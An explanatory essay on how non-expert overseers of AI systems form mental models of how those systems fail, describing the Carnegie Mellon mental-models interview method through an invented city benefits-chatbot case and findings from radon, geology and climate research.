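# How non-expert overseers form and revise mental models of AI system failure

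## Overseers, mental models and AI failure

An overseer of an AI system is a person with authority to approve, buy, fund, restrict or stop it. Procurement officers, company executives, board members, grant-makers and legislators all have this authority over some systems. Many are non-experts, which here means that they have no technical training in the system they oversee, though they may know a lot about law, medicine or public money. They still need some idea of how the system could go wrong, and the idea they work from is partial. Psychologists call this a mental model, a set of beliefs about how a thing works that a person uses to predict what it will do.

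A failure mode is a recurring way a system, or the people building and using it, can go wrong. An overseer's mental model of failure is roughly the failure modes she can think of and her beliefs about what causes each one and what would prevent it. Those beliefs affect which tests she asks for and what she writes into a contract.

### What overseers get to see

*AI RMF 1.0*, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups the people around an AI system by task. Those who handle procurement have the financial, legal or policy authority to acquire a model or service from outside. Those who handle governance are managers, senior leaders and board members, who are legally responsible for the organisation. End users, who work with the system for a specific purpose, form a separate group. One person can belong to two groups, as when a head teacher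 buys a marking tool and then marks essays with it. In a large organisation, though, the person who approves the purchase may never use the system.

The signing also comes early. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the US Department of Defense's main route for acquiring software, which has a planning phase and an execution phase. Programme teams write their test strategy during planning, before the cycles of building and delivery begin, so someone has to decide which failures to test for when there may be no system yet to watch.

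Someone who uses an AI system daily can learn where it fails more easily than an overseer who doesn't use it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who works with an advisory system for a year and concludes that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. She has learned part of the system's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The hospital's board, without that experience, has only the vendor's presentation, some accuracy figures and perhaps a report from a pilot.

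Overseers who rely on other people's accounts of an AI system may not get the information they need. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study of seven US local governments, found that many AI vendors were not cooperating with employees who tried to understand and reduce harms. Without that information, overseers rely on their own beliefs about AI. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) found that decision-makers' beliefs about what AI tools can do affect whether they adopt them, and that these beliefs are not always accurate. One interviewee thought that some professionals have had too little contact with modern machine learning to tell a good model from a poor one.

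### What a mental model is

The idea of mental models goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out alternatives on it. An engineer can then judge whether a bridge will bear a train without building several bridges and testing each one. Craik compared this with Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations the way the tide does. He added that any such model must break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates.

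According to the short history in *What are mental models?*, Craik still thought that people reason by verbal rules. Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist at Princeton, proposed instead that people picture the possibilities that fit what they know and check what holds in all of them. He summarised this theory in *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010). But working memory holds very few possibilities at once. In one set of experiments, people read two either-or statements about who was in which city and worked out what followed. When the statements left two possibilities open, just over 20% of participants from the general public answered correctly, compared with about 75% of Princeton students. When five possibilities were open, fewer than 5% of the general public and under 30% of the students did. The most common answers fitted only one of the possibilities.

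Johnson-Laird describes another experiment that bears more directly on approval. Participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and that some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drink wine. When "Italians" replaced "wine-drinkers" in the second statement, hardly anyone concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians. The inference is invalid both times, but people looked for a counterexample only when the conclusion struck them as absurd. A board member who hears that a tool did well in a trial, and finds it quite believable that it will do well in her hospital too, has no such prompt to look for a case where it fails. This is an extrapolation from logic puzzles. Doyle and Ford (1997) also point out in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* that some psychologists reject Johnson-Laird's account of the puzzles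 themselves and hold that people apply abstract rules.

For his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman watched experienced people use pocket calculators while they thought aloud. Their understanding was limited and full of gaps. They pressed the clear button several times, even on machines that did not need clearing. One woman wrote down partial results because she was afraid of erasing the memory, so her model of the calculator included the mistakes she was likely to make. Norman considered the extra presses a sensible simplification, because one cautious rule then works on every machine. He also took habits that people attributed to superstition as a sign of earlier difficulties with a device. An overseer who has never used a system lacks the caution that comes from such difficulties.

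In the later *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman explained that users do not learn the designer's model of a system directly. They build their own from what he called the system image, which is everything they encounter, including the knobs, error messages and manual. Norman was writing about users, but for many overseers the system image consists only of some documents and a demonstration, which the vendor usually prepares.

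Researchers have never settled on a single definition of "mental model". Johnson-Laird's models can be short-lived structures that people build while solving a problem. Doyle and Ford reserve the term for structures that last in memory and contain at least two variables and two causal links between them. On their account, a lone claim such as "biased data makes biased software" is only a belief or an assumption. Lasting models matter most for oversight, since an official can apply the same one to purchase after purchase. Research on AI still uses the term loosely. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in a workshop proposal titled *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers use it interchangeably with "folk theories" and "sensemaking". They also show how a wrong model can do damage even when the AI has not malfunctioned. A programmer who wrongly believes that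 an AI coding agent cannot read the files on her project's ignore list may send sensitive data to an outside company.

### Knowing what it does and knowing how it works

An overseer can know that a translation system garbles legal terms without knowing why, or know that it predicts one word after another without knowing which documents it garbles. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) calls a mental model *functional* if it covers what a system does and how to use it, and *structural* if it also covers how the system works inside. Definitions written for AI tend to stress behaviour. For example, *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a user's mental model as her understanding of the system's strengths, weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors.

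Knowing how a system works sometimes makes people better at overseeing it. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, where drivers who understand the system's logic are better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who know only the controls. Their own experiment had the opposite result. They recruited 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants and showed each one of two videos. One covered only how to use an assistant, while the other also explained how it worked. Everyone then wrote a cover letter with the assistant. The researchers had added spelling and grammar mistakes to its suggestions.

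The people who saw the fuller video understood the system better, with a median score of 6 against 5 on a short test. But they also wrote letters with more errors, a moderate difference (0.67 standard deviations), and accepted more of the flawed suggestions per word. Participants in both groups had noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes. Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust, in which people who feel they understand a system rely on it more. The result is far from settled, because a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, and fatigue may have contributed, since the fuller video was more than twice as long. The participants were also users catching typos, so the result may not apply to a board deciding on a purchase.

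Still, the experiment suggests that a lesson in how neural networks work does little to prepare someone to oversee one. An overseer most needs to know how the system behaves, especially where it fails, but she has to make decisions before she has seen much of its behaviour. She can learn about it from tests and from other organisations that already use the system. When those sources aren't enough, she has to infer likely failures from how the system works, which requires some knowledge of its structure.

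### Trust, attitude and perceived risk

Surveys about AI often ask how much people trust it, whether they like it, or how risky they think it is, but the answers don't show what people expect to happen. Doyle and Ford exclude attitudes from their definition of mental models because an attitude, unlike a model, does not represent anything outside the person. Perceived risk is closer to a mental model because it includes a guess at how likely and how bad harm would be, but a person can make that guess without a mechanism in mind.

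Suppose two members of a hospital board are considering software that reads chest X-rays, and both rate their trust in it at seven out of ten. One doesn't trust it fully because she expects it to crash on busy nights, so she asks for a service guarantee and a backup server. The other expects it to miss disease in patients who differ from those in its training images, so he asks for a trial on the hospital's own scans. A trust survey would record the same score for both, although of their requests, only the trial might reveal that the software misses disease in some patients.

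Mental models therefore help explain trust. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy's review of 88 empirical studies, says one reason to elicit mental models is that they can explain why people use, rely on, trust or reject a system. If an overseer's trust changed but her mental model did not, she would still ask for the same wrong safeguard.

### How learned systems fail

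Most office software follows rules written by programmers. If a payroll program deducts too much tax, a programmer may have entered the wrong threshold, and the program repeats the mistake for everyone on the same salary until someone corrects it. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead. Norman observed that mental models lack firm boundaries and that people mix up similar devices, so an overseer may well apply her mental model of payroll software to a learned system, where it misleads her in several ways.

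A learned system can fail even when its code contains no mistakes. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that such a system's behaviour is hard to specify in advance because it depends on the data and on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The system may also fail without an error message, and *AI Assurance* (2026) argues that the most dangerous failures produce wrong answers that look right. An overseer who expects failures to be visible will assume that a system is working when it shows no errors.

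Performance can also fall when the system meets data unlike its training data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the condition for a predictive system this way:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y)$$

Here *x* stands for the inputs, *y* for the correct answers, and *P* for how often each combination occurs, in training on the left and in real use on the right. The two sides can differ even when the inputs look the same. For example, a lender's model may have learned from loans made in good years. In a recession, applicants may have the same incomes and jobs as before, but more of them default. Checking the applications alone would not reveal the change. Whether such a difference causes harm depends largely on which features change and how robust the system is. It can cause harm in rare, serious cases while average accuracy hardly changes, and an overseer who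 sees only the average will miss it.

Conventional software usually changes through managed releases, as Lugo and Davis note, but a customer may not know that a learned system has changed at all. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from March 2023, when developers who used OpenAI's GPT-4 through its programming interface reported that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style. OpenAI had announced no update, and no monitoring alert went off. The change came to light through posts on a developer forum about 168 hours after it began. An update can do harm even when it improves overall accuracy. If the new version is worse on elderly patients, the doctor with a year's experience of the old one will trust it too much with those patients, and the board's approval will also have been based on the old version.

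NIST lists risks that are "new or increased" in AI systems compared with ordinary software, including training data that does not represent the intended use and the difficulty of deciding what to test. *AI Assurance* goes further and concludes that AI systems are a different kind of infrastructure. That seems too strong, because programmed software also meets inputs that nobody planned for and can also change overnight. On either view, an overseer's mental model of failure leaves out a good deal if it includes only bugs and outages. Official guidance does not always fill these gaps. Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI programme through the Pentagon's planning documents and found weak or absent direction on training data, when to retrain a model and how to handle declining performance.

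### What research on overseers has to find out

A blind spot is a failure mode that matters to an overseer's decision and that she omits or gets wrong without knowing it. Her lack of awareness matters because it leaves her no reason to ask for help. Norman found that people's models include a sense of how sure they are, and a procurement officer who knows that she does not understand updates can ask somebody who does.

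Drawing out beliefs that an overseer may never have put into words is called elicitation, and one established method is a long, open-ended interview. In Norman's notation, *M(t)* is a person's mental model of a system *t*, but a researcher ends up with *C(M(t))*, the researcher's own conception of that model. Doyle and Ford warn that people may invent an explanation on the spot because they were asked for one, or give the answer they think the researcher wants.

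Identifying where overseers' mental models diverge from those of experts requires an expert account to compare them with. For AI, that account is itself incomplete. NIST lists the difficulty of predicting failure modes in large pre-trained models among the risks that AI adds.

Elicitation might expose an overseer's blind spots before approval, while the decision can still change. The interviewer would have to find a failure mode the overseer had missed without suggesting it, and the overseer would then have to act on it. Overseers may not always do so. The letter-writers who understood their assistant better knew that it made mistakes and still let more of them through.

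## The mental models interview, step by step

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a way to find out what people don't know about a hazard without teaching them about it. Ann Bostrom, Baruch Fischhoff and Granger Morgan described the method in *Characterizing Mental Models of Hazardous Processes* (1992), a paper about radon, the radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. With Cynthia Atman, they expanded it into a book, *Risk Communication* (2001). They wanted to help people write better leaflets about hazards, so the full method ends with a leaflet, but researchers can also use the interviews without producing one.

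Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, one of the book's chapters, complain about how organisations usually write about risk. They ask technical experts what the public should hear, pass the draft around a committee, and may blame the public if it misses the point. The chapter recommends concentrating on things that people need to know and don't know already. To identify those things, a writer has to find out what people need to know and what they currently believe. The method has five steps:

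1. Draw an influence diagram of what specialists know about the risk.
2. Interview a small number of people, beginning with a very general question and moving to specific ones.
3. Give a larger group a questionnaire to find out how common the interviewees' beliefs are.
4. Draft a communication that fills the important gaps and corrects the important mistakes.
5. Test the draft on people like its intended readers, then revise it.

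Other accounts divide the work differently. Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, lists four steps, starting with the interviews. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, list five but leave out the questionnaire.

### The expert diagram

An influence diagram is a drawing of the factors that affect an outcome, with arrows showing which factor affects which. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff explain that an arrow belongs between two factors when knowing one should change your prediction of the other. A diagram about COVID-19 would have an arrow from age to severe illness, for example. Decision analysts developed these diagrams, and they can attach probabilities to them. If $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the uncertain factors, then

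$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

where a factor's parents are the factors with arrows pointing straight at it. A missing arrow therefore means something too. Once you know a factor's parents, nothing further upstream should change your prediction. The interviews don't require any of these probabilities, because the researcher uses the diagram mainly as a list of things that a person could mention.

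In an invented example, a city manager has to decide whether to approve a vendor's chatbot that would answer residents' questions about housing and food benefits. A researcher wants to know how she thinks the chatbot could go wrong. He would start by reading the literature on such systems and consulting specialists, such as a machine-learning engineer, a benefits lawyer and someone who has run a telephone help line.

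None of them needs to know everything in the finished diagram. According to *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* (2001), another chapter of the book, an "expert model" pools knowledge that perhaps no single expert has, and building one can force experts to think systematically about their field. The chapter also warns that much of what experts know is too detailed or irrelevant to the decision. The city manager can approve the chatbot, reject it or set conditions, so a factor belongs in the diagram if it could affect her choice. The vendor's ability to update the chatbot without telling the city belongs there, since she could demand notice in the contract, but the internal design of the neural network probably doesn't.

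The choice of experts matters a great deal because the researcher will judge everyone else's beliefs against the experts' diagram. On contested topics, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, consider it an ethical requirement to include experts with opposing views. They also recommend confidentiality, so that experts can depart from the norms of their field or institution. Confidentiality seems especially important for AI, where some of the people who know most about a system work for the company selling it.

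### From general questions to specific ones

The diagram has to be largely finished before anyone designs the interview, because it determines which topics to cover. But the interviewee shouldn't be able to tell what the diagram contains. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) write in *Mental Models Interviews* that the goal is to get people to talk as much as possible while imposing as little as possible of anyone else's ideas and vocabulary.

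The radon interviews opened with "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." After that, the interviewer mostly repeated things the person had already mentioned and asked for more. In an example from *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values* (Morgan, 1997), someone mentions that radon comes in through the basement, and the interviewer asks them to say more about that. Likewise, if the city manager worries that the chatbot will "get the rules wrong", the researcher asks her to say more about getting the rules wrong. He doesn't introduce the word "hallucination", even if he is sure that is what she means.

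Once the interviewee has run out of things to say, the interviewer asks more specific questions. Bostrom's prompts for radon covered how people are exposed to it, what it does to them, how they can test for it and reduce it, how it compares with risks such as smoking, and whether the interviewee's own home was at risk. Participants in the radon study also sorted photographs. For the chatbot, the researcher might ask how a wrong answer could come about, how it would reach a resident, what would happen to that resident, how the city would find out and what it could do.

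This kind of interviewing is harder than it sounds. For the first radon interviews, the Carnegie Mellon team sent engineering graduate students to record conversations with their friends. Morgan recalls that within minutes, most of the friends had realised that the student knew a lot about radon and were questioning him. The team then hired a public health nurse and trained her to interview like Eliza, a 1960s computer program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements back into questions. *Sample transcripts of mental model interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) includes a radon interview in which the interviewee asks for information and the interviewer puts off answering.

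Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, advise interviewers to wait while people search for words and not to react when they say something wrong. In their experience, experts on the topic find it especially hard to avoid teaching the person they are interviewing. That would make the chatbot's engineer a poor choice to interview the city manager. They also advise against using focus groups to study what individuals understand, because people in groups tend to keep quiet about beliefs that the others don't share. A researcher studying a hospital board should therefore interview its members one at a time.

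### Coding a transcript

Two people read each transcript separately and mark which of the diagram's concepts the interviewee mentioned. In the radon study, statements that matched something in the diagram were mapped onto it, and the rest went on a separate list of non-expert beliefs. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom add new codes for topics the experts left out, especially when these concern a decision the experts hadn't considered. They also have experts highlight possible misunderstandings in the interviews.

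The coders have to decide how exact a statement must be to count as a match. In the radon interviews, 63% of people said that radon causes cancer, but only 21% said that it causes lung cancer. A coder who accepts "cancer" as a match for "lung cancer" will credit people with far more knowledge than a stricter coder will.

The coders first practise on interviews that aren't part of the study. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom consider 70% agreement relatively good for a complicated scheme. Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, however, so researchers usually correct for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

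$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of judgements on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders check a transcript against 20 concepts. Each finds 8 of them, but they agree on only 7 of those 8. They have given the same verdict on 18 concepts out of 20, or 90%. By chance they would have agreed on 52% ($0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6$), so kappa is about 0.79. If they keep disagreeing because two concepts are too similar to tell apart, they can merge them.

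### Scoring the city manager

In the invented case, the experts' diagram has 20 concepts, all listed in the table. The city manager raises 11 concepts in her interview. Eight match the diagram, two are mistaken, and one is true but missing from it.

| Part of the diagram | Concepts the manager raised | Concepts she did not raise |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong answers arise | The chatbot invents rules; its source documents go out of date; it does worse in some languages | It does worse on unusual households; rewording a question can change the answer; vendor updates change its behaviour; the vendor's test questions differ from residents' questions |
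| How they reach residents | Residents can't easily check an answer; the city's name makes them trust it | Wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones; people in urgent need act on the first answer; staff stop checking after a while |
| What happens next | Eligible people don't apply; the city faces complaints | Some people receive too much and have to repay it; one mistake can affect many residents |
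| What the city can do | Pass hard cases to a person | Test the chatbot on past questions; read a sample of conversations; suspend the service |

The simplest score is coverage, the share of the experts' concepts that she raised:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{expert concepts raised}}{\text{concepts in the expert diagram}} = \frac{8}{20} = 40\%$$

Coverage ignores her mistakes. Bostrom keeps completeness separate from accuracy, and reports that participants in the team's studies had knowledge that was less accurate than it was complete. Some of their beliefs were wrong, while others were too general or too far from any decision they might face. A rough measure of the city manager's accuracy is the share of her own concepts that are true:

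$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{true concepts raised}}{\text{all concepts raised}} = \frac{8 + 1}{11} \approx 82\%$$

Counting only the concepts that match the diagram would lower her accuracy to 8 out of 11, or 73%, and penalize her for knowing something the experts had missed.

Both scores are of little use without the list of concepts behind them, because they count every concept equally. Another manager could also get 40% by naming all four safeguards and four of the things that can go wrong. This manager named only one safeguard. She can describe several problems with the chatbot but has few ideas about what to put in the contract.

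She believes that the chatbot learns from every conversation and so will gradually correct itself, but this product does not learn from its users. Her belief may explain why she never suggested reading a sample of conversations, since she would see little need to look for mistakes that she expects to disappear. A briefing that recommended regular checks might not persuade her unless it first explained that the chatbot will repeat a mistake until somebody fixes it.

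She also mistakenly believes that the chatbot will say so when it doesn't know an answer. If it rarely said this during a pilot, she would take that as a good sign, although the chatbot might have been giving confident wrong answers. The researcher now knows that a count of unanswered questions would mislead her.

The extra concept concerns the city's staff. The manager mentions that nobody can get through to the benefits office by phone during the first week of the month. The experts had listed passing hard cases to a person as a safeguard, but by her account it won't work for one week in four. This is a gap in the experts' knowledge, and Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend adding such factors to the expert model. The diagram then has 21 concepts, nine of which she raised, so her coverage rises to 43%.

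An early criticism of this kind of research also rests on the possibility that the experts are wrong. Johnson (1993), in *Advancing Understanding of Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception*, objects to treating expert knowledge as the baseline and assuming that ordinary people simply have less of it. Farmers, for instance, may doubt an official claim because they have seen how much conditions vary from place to place. Adding interviewees' concepts to the diagram answers part of this objection. But the experts still decide which additions are true, and they are most likely to reject a correct belief when it contradicts something they all believe.

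### What silence means

The city manager's coverage score is 40%, but she may know some of the 12 concepts she didn't mention. People leave things out of an interview because they seem too obvious to say or because they didn't come to mind.

In the radon study, half of the participants mentioned no way of reducing radon in a house during the conversation, even though the interviewer asked about it directly. When Bostrom's team also counted what people said during the photograph task, only a fifth had mentioned none. So around three in ten participants mentioned a method only when they looked at photographs.

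This is why the interview has stages. If someone mentions a concept in reply to the opening question, it comes to mind easily. If she mentions it only after a specific prompt, she knows it but might not think of it by herself. If she doesn't mention it even then, it becomes more plausible, though not certain, that she doesn't know it. Suppose the city manager raised five of her eight matching concepts before the specific prompts began. Her coverage would be 25% without prompting and 40% with it, and both figures are worth reporting.

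For an overseer, the unprompted figure may be the more important of the two. When she reads a contract, nobody shows her photographs or asks how the city would find out about a wrong answer. If she knows that vendor updates can change a chatbot's behaviour but doesn't think of it until after she has signed, the city gets the same contract as if she hadn't known. Not mentioning a risk in the interview doesn't prove that she is unaware of it, but it can be a sign that she won't think of it when she needs to.

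### Questions that plant beliefs

Asking people about a specific danger may give them the idea. Morgan considers this one of the two most serious problems with ordinary surveys, because a researcher can't tell whether people already knew something or worked it out from the questions. If the researcher asks the city manager whether updates to the chatbot worry her, she will probably say yes, but he will learn very little about what she thought before he asked.

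The Carnegie Mellon method puts the open questions first, so that people describe their own beliefs before the interviewer can influence them. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom give an example from interviews about smart meters, which utility companies were installing to charge more for electricity at peak times. The interviewers first asked what people had heard about the meters. People liked the idea but expected the meters to show how much power each appliance used and suggest ways to save. A more specific question at the start would have revealed what the meters were for, and the researchers would have missed the misconception.

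The order of the questions protects only the early answers. The city manager's answers after the specific prompts reflect both her earlier beliefs and what she has picked up from the questions, so a second interview a month later wouldn't start from the same place. An opening question can't be completely open either. Morgan describes a survey whose pilot version asked people to list risks that worried them. They listed losing their jobs, the state of their love lives and eternal damnation, and the researchers then narrowed the question to risks to health, safety and the environment. Asking how a chatbot might "go wrong" likewise suggests to the interviewee that it can fail.

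Open questions also do little about Doyle and Ford's worry that people invent explanations because they are asked for one. A prompt like "Tell me more about that" could easily encourage invention. Asking people how sure they are, as some of the later questionnaires do, partly addresses this, since people may not be very confident in an explanation they have just made up.

### How many interviews

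Morgan recommends about 20 interviews before moving on to the questionnaire, though they take a lot of work and can produce a thick stack of transcripts. When the team plotted new concepts against the number of interviews, very few new ones appeared after about 20, provided the interviewees came from a reasonably well-defined audience. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to find the most common beliefs.

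Simple probability explains why new beliefs become rare. If a share $p$ of the audience holds a belief, and everyone who holds it mentions it, the chance of hearing it at least once in $n$ interviews is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 15 interviews, a researcher has a more than 99% chance of hearing a belief that 30% of people hold. With 20 interviews, the chance is 88% for a belief that 10% hold, but only 33% for one that 2% hold. The common beliefs all turn up early, leaving only rare ones to find.

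This also means that a researcher can stop hearing new beliefs long before hearing them all. Imagine an audience with 10 common beliefs, each held by 30% of people, and 20 rare ones, each held by 5%. The first interview would produce four new beliefs on average, and the twentieth about 0.4. A researcher who stopped there because so few new beliefs were appearing would miss about seven of the 20 rare ones. That hardly matters for a leaflet, which can't cover every odd idea, but it matters more if the person who has to approve the system holds one of them.

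### The confirmatory questionnaire

Interviews with 20 people can't show how common a belief is. In one of the team's early interviews about power lines, a man said that radiation leaks out of nuclear power plants, travels along the lines and leaks onto people. Morgan writes that the researchers "thought we had a serious problem", but later studies showed that few people believed this. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe the opposite case, in which a few interviewees in HIV research had mistaken ideas about how to use condoms. A survey then found that these ideas were common, even among people who otherwise knew a lot, and that people who held them tended to have less safe sex.

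The questionnaire also addresses the objection that interviews cost too much, by turning the interviewees' beliefs into statements that hundreds of people can judge quickly. The radon version mixed correct statements with misconceptions, including that some radon comes from rotting garbage. Respondents could answer true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false or false.

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom later argued against the "don't know" option because it discourages people from revealing beliefs they hold with little confidence. They prefer asking people to choose true or false and then say how sure they are, from 50% (just guessing) to 100%. These ratings are particularly useful for finding blind spots, such as that of a city manager who is 100% sure that the chatbot learns from its conversations. A manager who is only 55% sure already knows she might be wrong.

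The statements need careful wording. When the team studied the fields around power lines, they found it hard to write statements that ordinary people could understand and that every physicist would answer the same way. People can misread even simple words. In some surveys, unmarried people living with someone of the opposite sex didn't tick "living with a partner" because they thought "partner" referred only to gay couples. Researchers can catch such problems by having a few people read a draft aloud and explain their answers as they go.

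The questionnaire can also mislead the people who fill it in, because repeated exposure to false statements can lead them to remember those statements as true. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom suggest that giving people the right answers before they leave may reduce this effect.

Researchers who use a questionnaire still need the interviews. Without them, they could ask only about beliefs they had thought of themselves, and they would probably have missed the belief about rotting garbage.

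### Drafting and testing

The researcher now compares the experts' diagram with what people believe and decides what to write. *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) presents methods for choosing a text's content, structure and organisation. The city manager doesn't need to read about all 20 concepts, so a two-page briefing could leave out most of the eight she raised and concentrate on the safeguards she missed and her two mistaken beliefs.

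The briefing should probably not list those beliefs as myths with the facts beside them. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin cite evidence that people who read brochures in this format are more likely to remember the myths than people who read brochures that give only the facts. The briefing could say that the chatbot repeats its mistakes until somebody corrects them, without mentioning the idea that it learns from conversations.

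The briefing also shouldn't push the manager towards approval or rejection. Bostrom distinguishes messages that try to change what people do, such as advice to stop smoking, from messages that help people decide according to their own values. She places the mental models approach in the second group. A manager who understands the risks might still approve the chatbot because residents currently wait three weeks for an answer.

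The researcher then tests the draft, because even communication specialists are bad at predicting how readers will react. An industry association commissioned three leading experts to write a manual for chemical plant managers, which included 14 sample risk comparisons that the experts rated from better to worse. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed the comparisons to several groups of people, they found no correlation between the experts' ratings and the readers'.

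One simple test is to have people say what they're thinking as they read. In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) combine this with a true-false test and problems for readers to solve. For a larger trial, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend giving the text to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with people who didn't get it. If a test leads to new wording, the experts should check that it is still accurate.

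The problems may be the most revealing test for an overseer. The researcher could give the city manager a pilot report showing that the chatbot answered 98% of questions, and ask what else she would want to know before signing. If the briefing has worked, she will ask how many of those answers were right.

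## What interviews about physical hazards found

Researchers have studied mental models of physical hazards for more than thirty years. Scientists also understand most of these hazards better than anyone understands how AI systems fail, so researchers can more easily tell when a non-expert is wrong about them.

Experts and the public disagreed sharply about radon. For a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked indoor radon at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems, along with workers' exposure to chemicals. In opinion polls around the same time, the public ranked it much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. Bostrom (1997) explains in *Risk Perceptions* that some disagreements of this kind are about values. People may mind a risk more if someone has imposed it on them or if it could kill many people at once. But people also have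 different beliefs about how a hazard works, and mental models interviews are designed to identify these beliefs.

People's beliefs about a hazard can differ from an expert's in several ways. They may lack a concept that matters, hold a false one, borrow one from a hazard they know better, or believe something too vague to act on. These categories overlap, since a borrowed concept is often false.

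### Missing and false concepts

In the 1992 radon study, a fifth of the 24 interviewees never named a way to reduce radon, even when prompted with photographs. The figure is rough because the sample was small, but the gap is serious because people have little reason to test a house for radon if they think they can do nothing about the result.

Other people had never heard of radon. Bostrom cites a survey from the early 1990s in which this was true of 39% of people in the state of Georgia. The figure was 31% among white residents and 60% among everyone else.

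A false belief can have the same effect as a missing one. Most people's radon exposure comes from the soil under the house, but some people thought it came mainly from industrial or mining waste. Someone who believes this and lives nowhere near a mine will probably not buy a test kit. Bostrom considers this kind of error fairly typical, and says most errors about hazards involve missing details or too much attention to a minor cause.

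Gibson, Stewart and colleagues (2016), in *A "mental models" approach to the communication of subsurface hydrology and hazards*, studied what people in south-west England think lies beneath them. They conducted 29 interviews in three villages, one with a history of tin and copper mining, one near a working tungsten mine and one with little connection to geology. Interviewees were given a one-metre whiteboard cube with an aerial photograph of their village on top, and drew on its sides what they expected to find underground.

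The geologists drew across several sides of the cube and used hills and outcrops to work out what was below, while the villagers drew on only one side. One woman drew a new ground level partway down, as if the photograph on top were unrelated to her drawing. Villagers also talked a lot about water, which the geologists had treated as secondary, and several described underground rivers. They generally didn't connect flooding with geology and blamed it on human activity on floodplains.

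Gibson and colleagues then sent a questionnaire to all 5,214 households in the area. Of those who answered the relevant question, 78.9% agreed that water naturally forms channels underground to flow through rock. Only 49.5% knew that water can pass through solid rock, while 28.6% said it couldn't and 21.8% didn't know.

These figures call for some caution because only 228 people replied, about 4% of households, and they may have been unusually interested in geology. The statement about channels is also partly true, since water does dissolve channels through limestone. Many respondents added a note to the question about solid rock saying that the answer depended on the type of rock. A questionnaire that offers only "agree" and "disagree" can make people look more mistaken than they are.

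### Concepts borrowed from a more familiar hazard

When global warming first became news, people tried to understand it in terms of things they already knew. Kempton (1990), in *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming*, interviewed Americans from many backgrounds, most of whom had heard of the greenhouse effect. They fitted it into four existing categories: the thinning of the ozone layer, ordinary air pollution, photosynthesis, and the temperature differences they had felt between seasons and places.

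Bostrom and colleagues (1994) found the confusion with ozone again in their interviews for *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* Their interviewees thought that warming was bad and very likely, and many believed it had already started, but they were often wrong about its cause.

A survey based on this research went to well-educated people in Pittsburgh in 1992. In *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010) gave the same questions to a similar group in 2009, after years of heavy news coverage. The later group rarely mentioned ozone as a cause of warming and was far more likely to name energy use. But many didn't fully appreciate that the main cause is carbon dioxide, or that most of it comes from burning fossil fuels.

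Other surveys from about that time suggest that the ozone mistake persisted. According to Discover's *Americans Flunk Global Warming*, large majorities in a 2010 national survey believed that the ozone hole and aerosol spray cans contributed to warming. The Pittsburgh respondents were better educated than the country as a whole, which may explain part of the difference. The question format probably matters too, because people in Pittsburgh had to come up with causes themselves, whereas the national survey apparently named the ozone hole and spray cans for them. People can still agree with a suggested cause after they have stopped thinking of it on their own.

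People have also applied their understanding of ordinary air pollution to carbon dioxide, and this mistake is harder to notice. Smog and soot stay in the air for hours or days, but much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays there for hundreds of years. Dryden, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain in the Atmosphere*, surveyed 119 people by post in the county around Pittsburgh and 1,013 people across the country online. They asked how long each would take to fall back to its old level if the world's factories, vehicles and power plants stopped emitting it. Just over 70% of respondents in both surveys gave the same answer for both substances. The typical answer was decades, which is far too long for air pollution and far too short for carbon dioxide.

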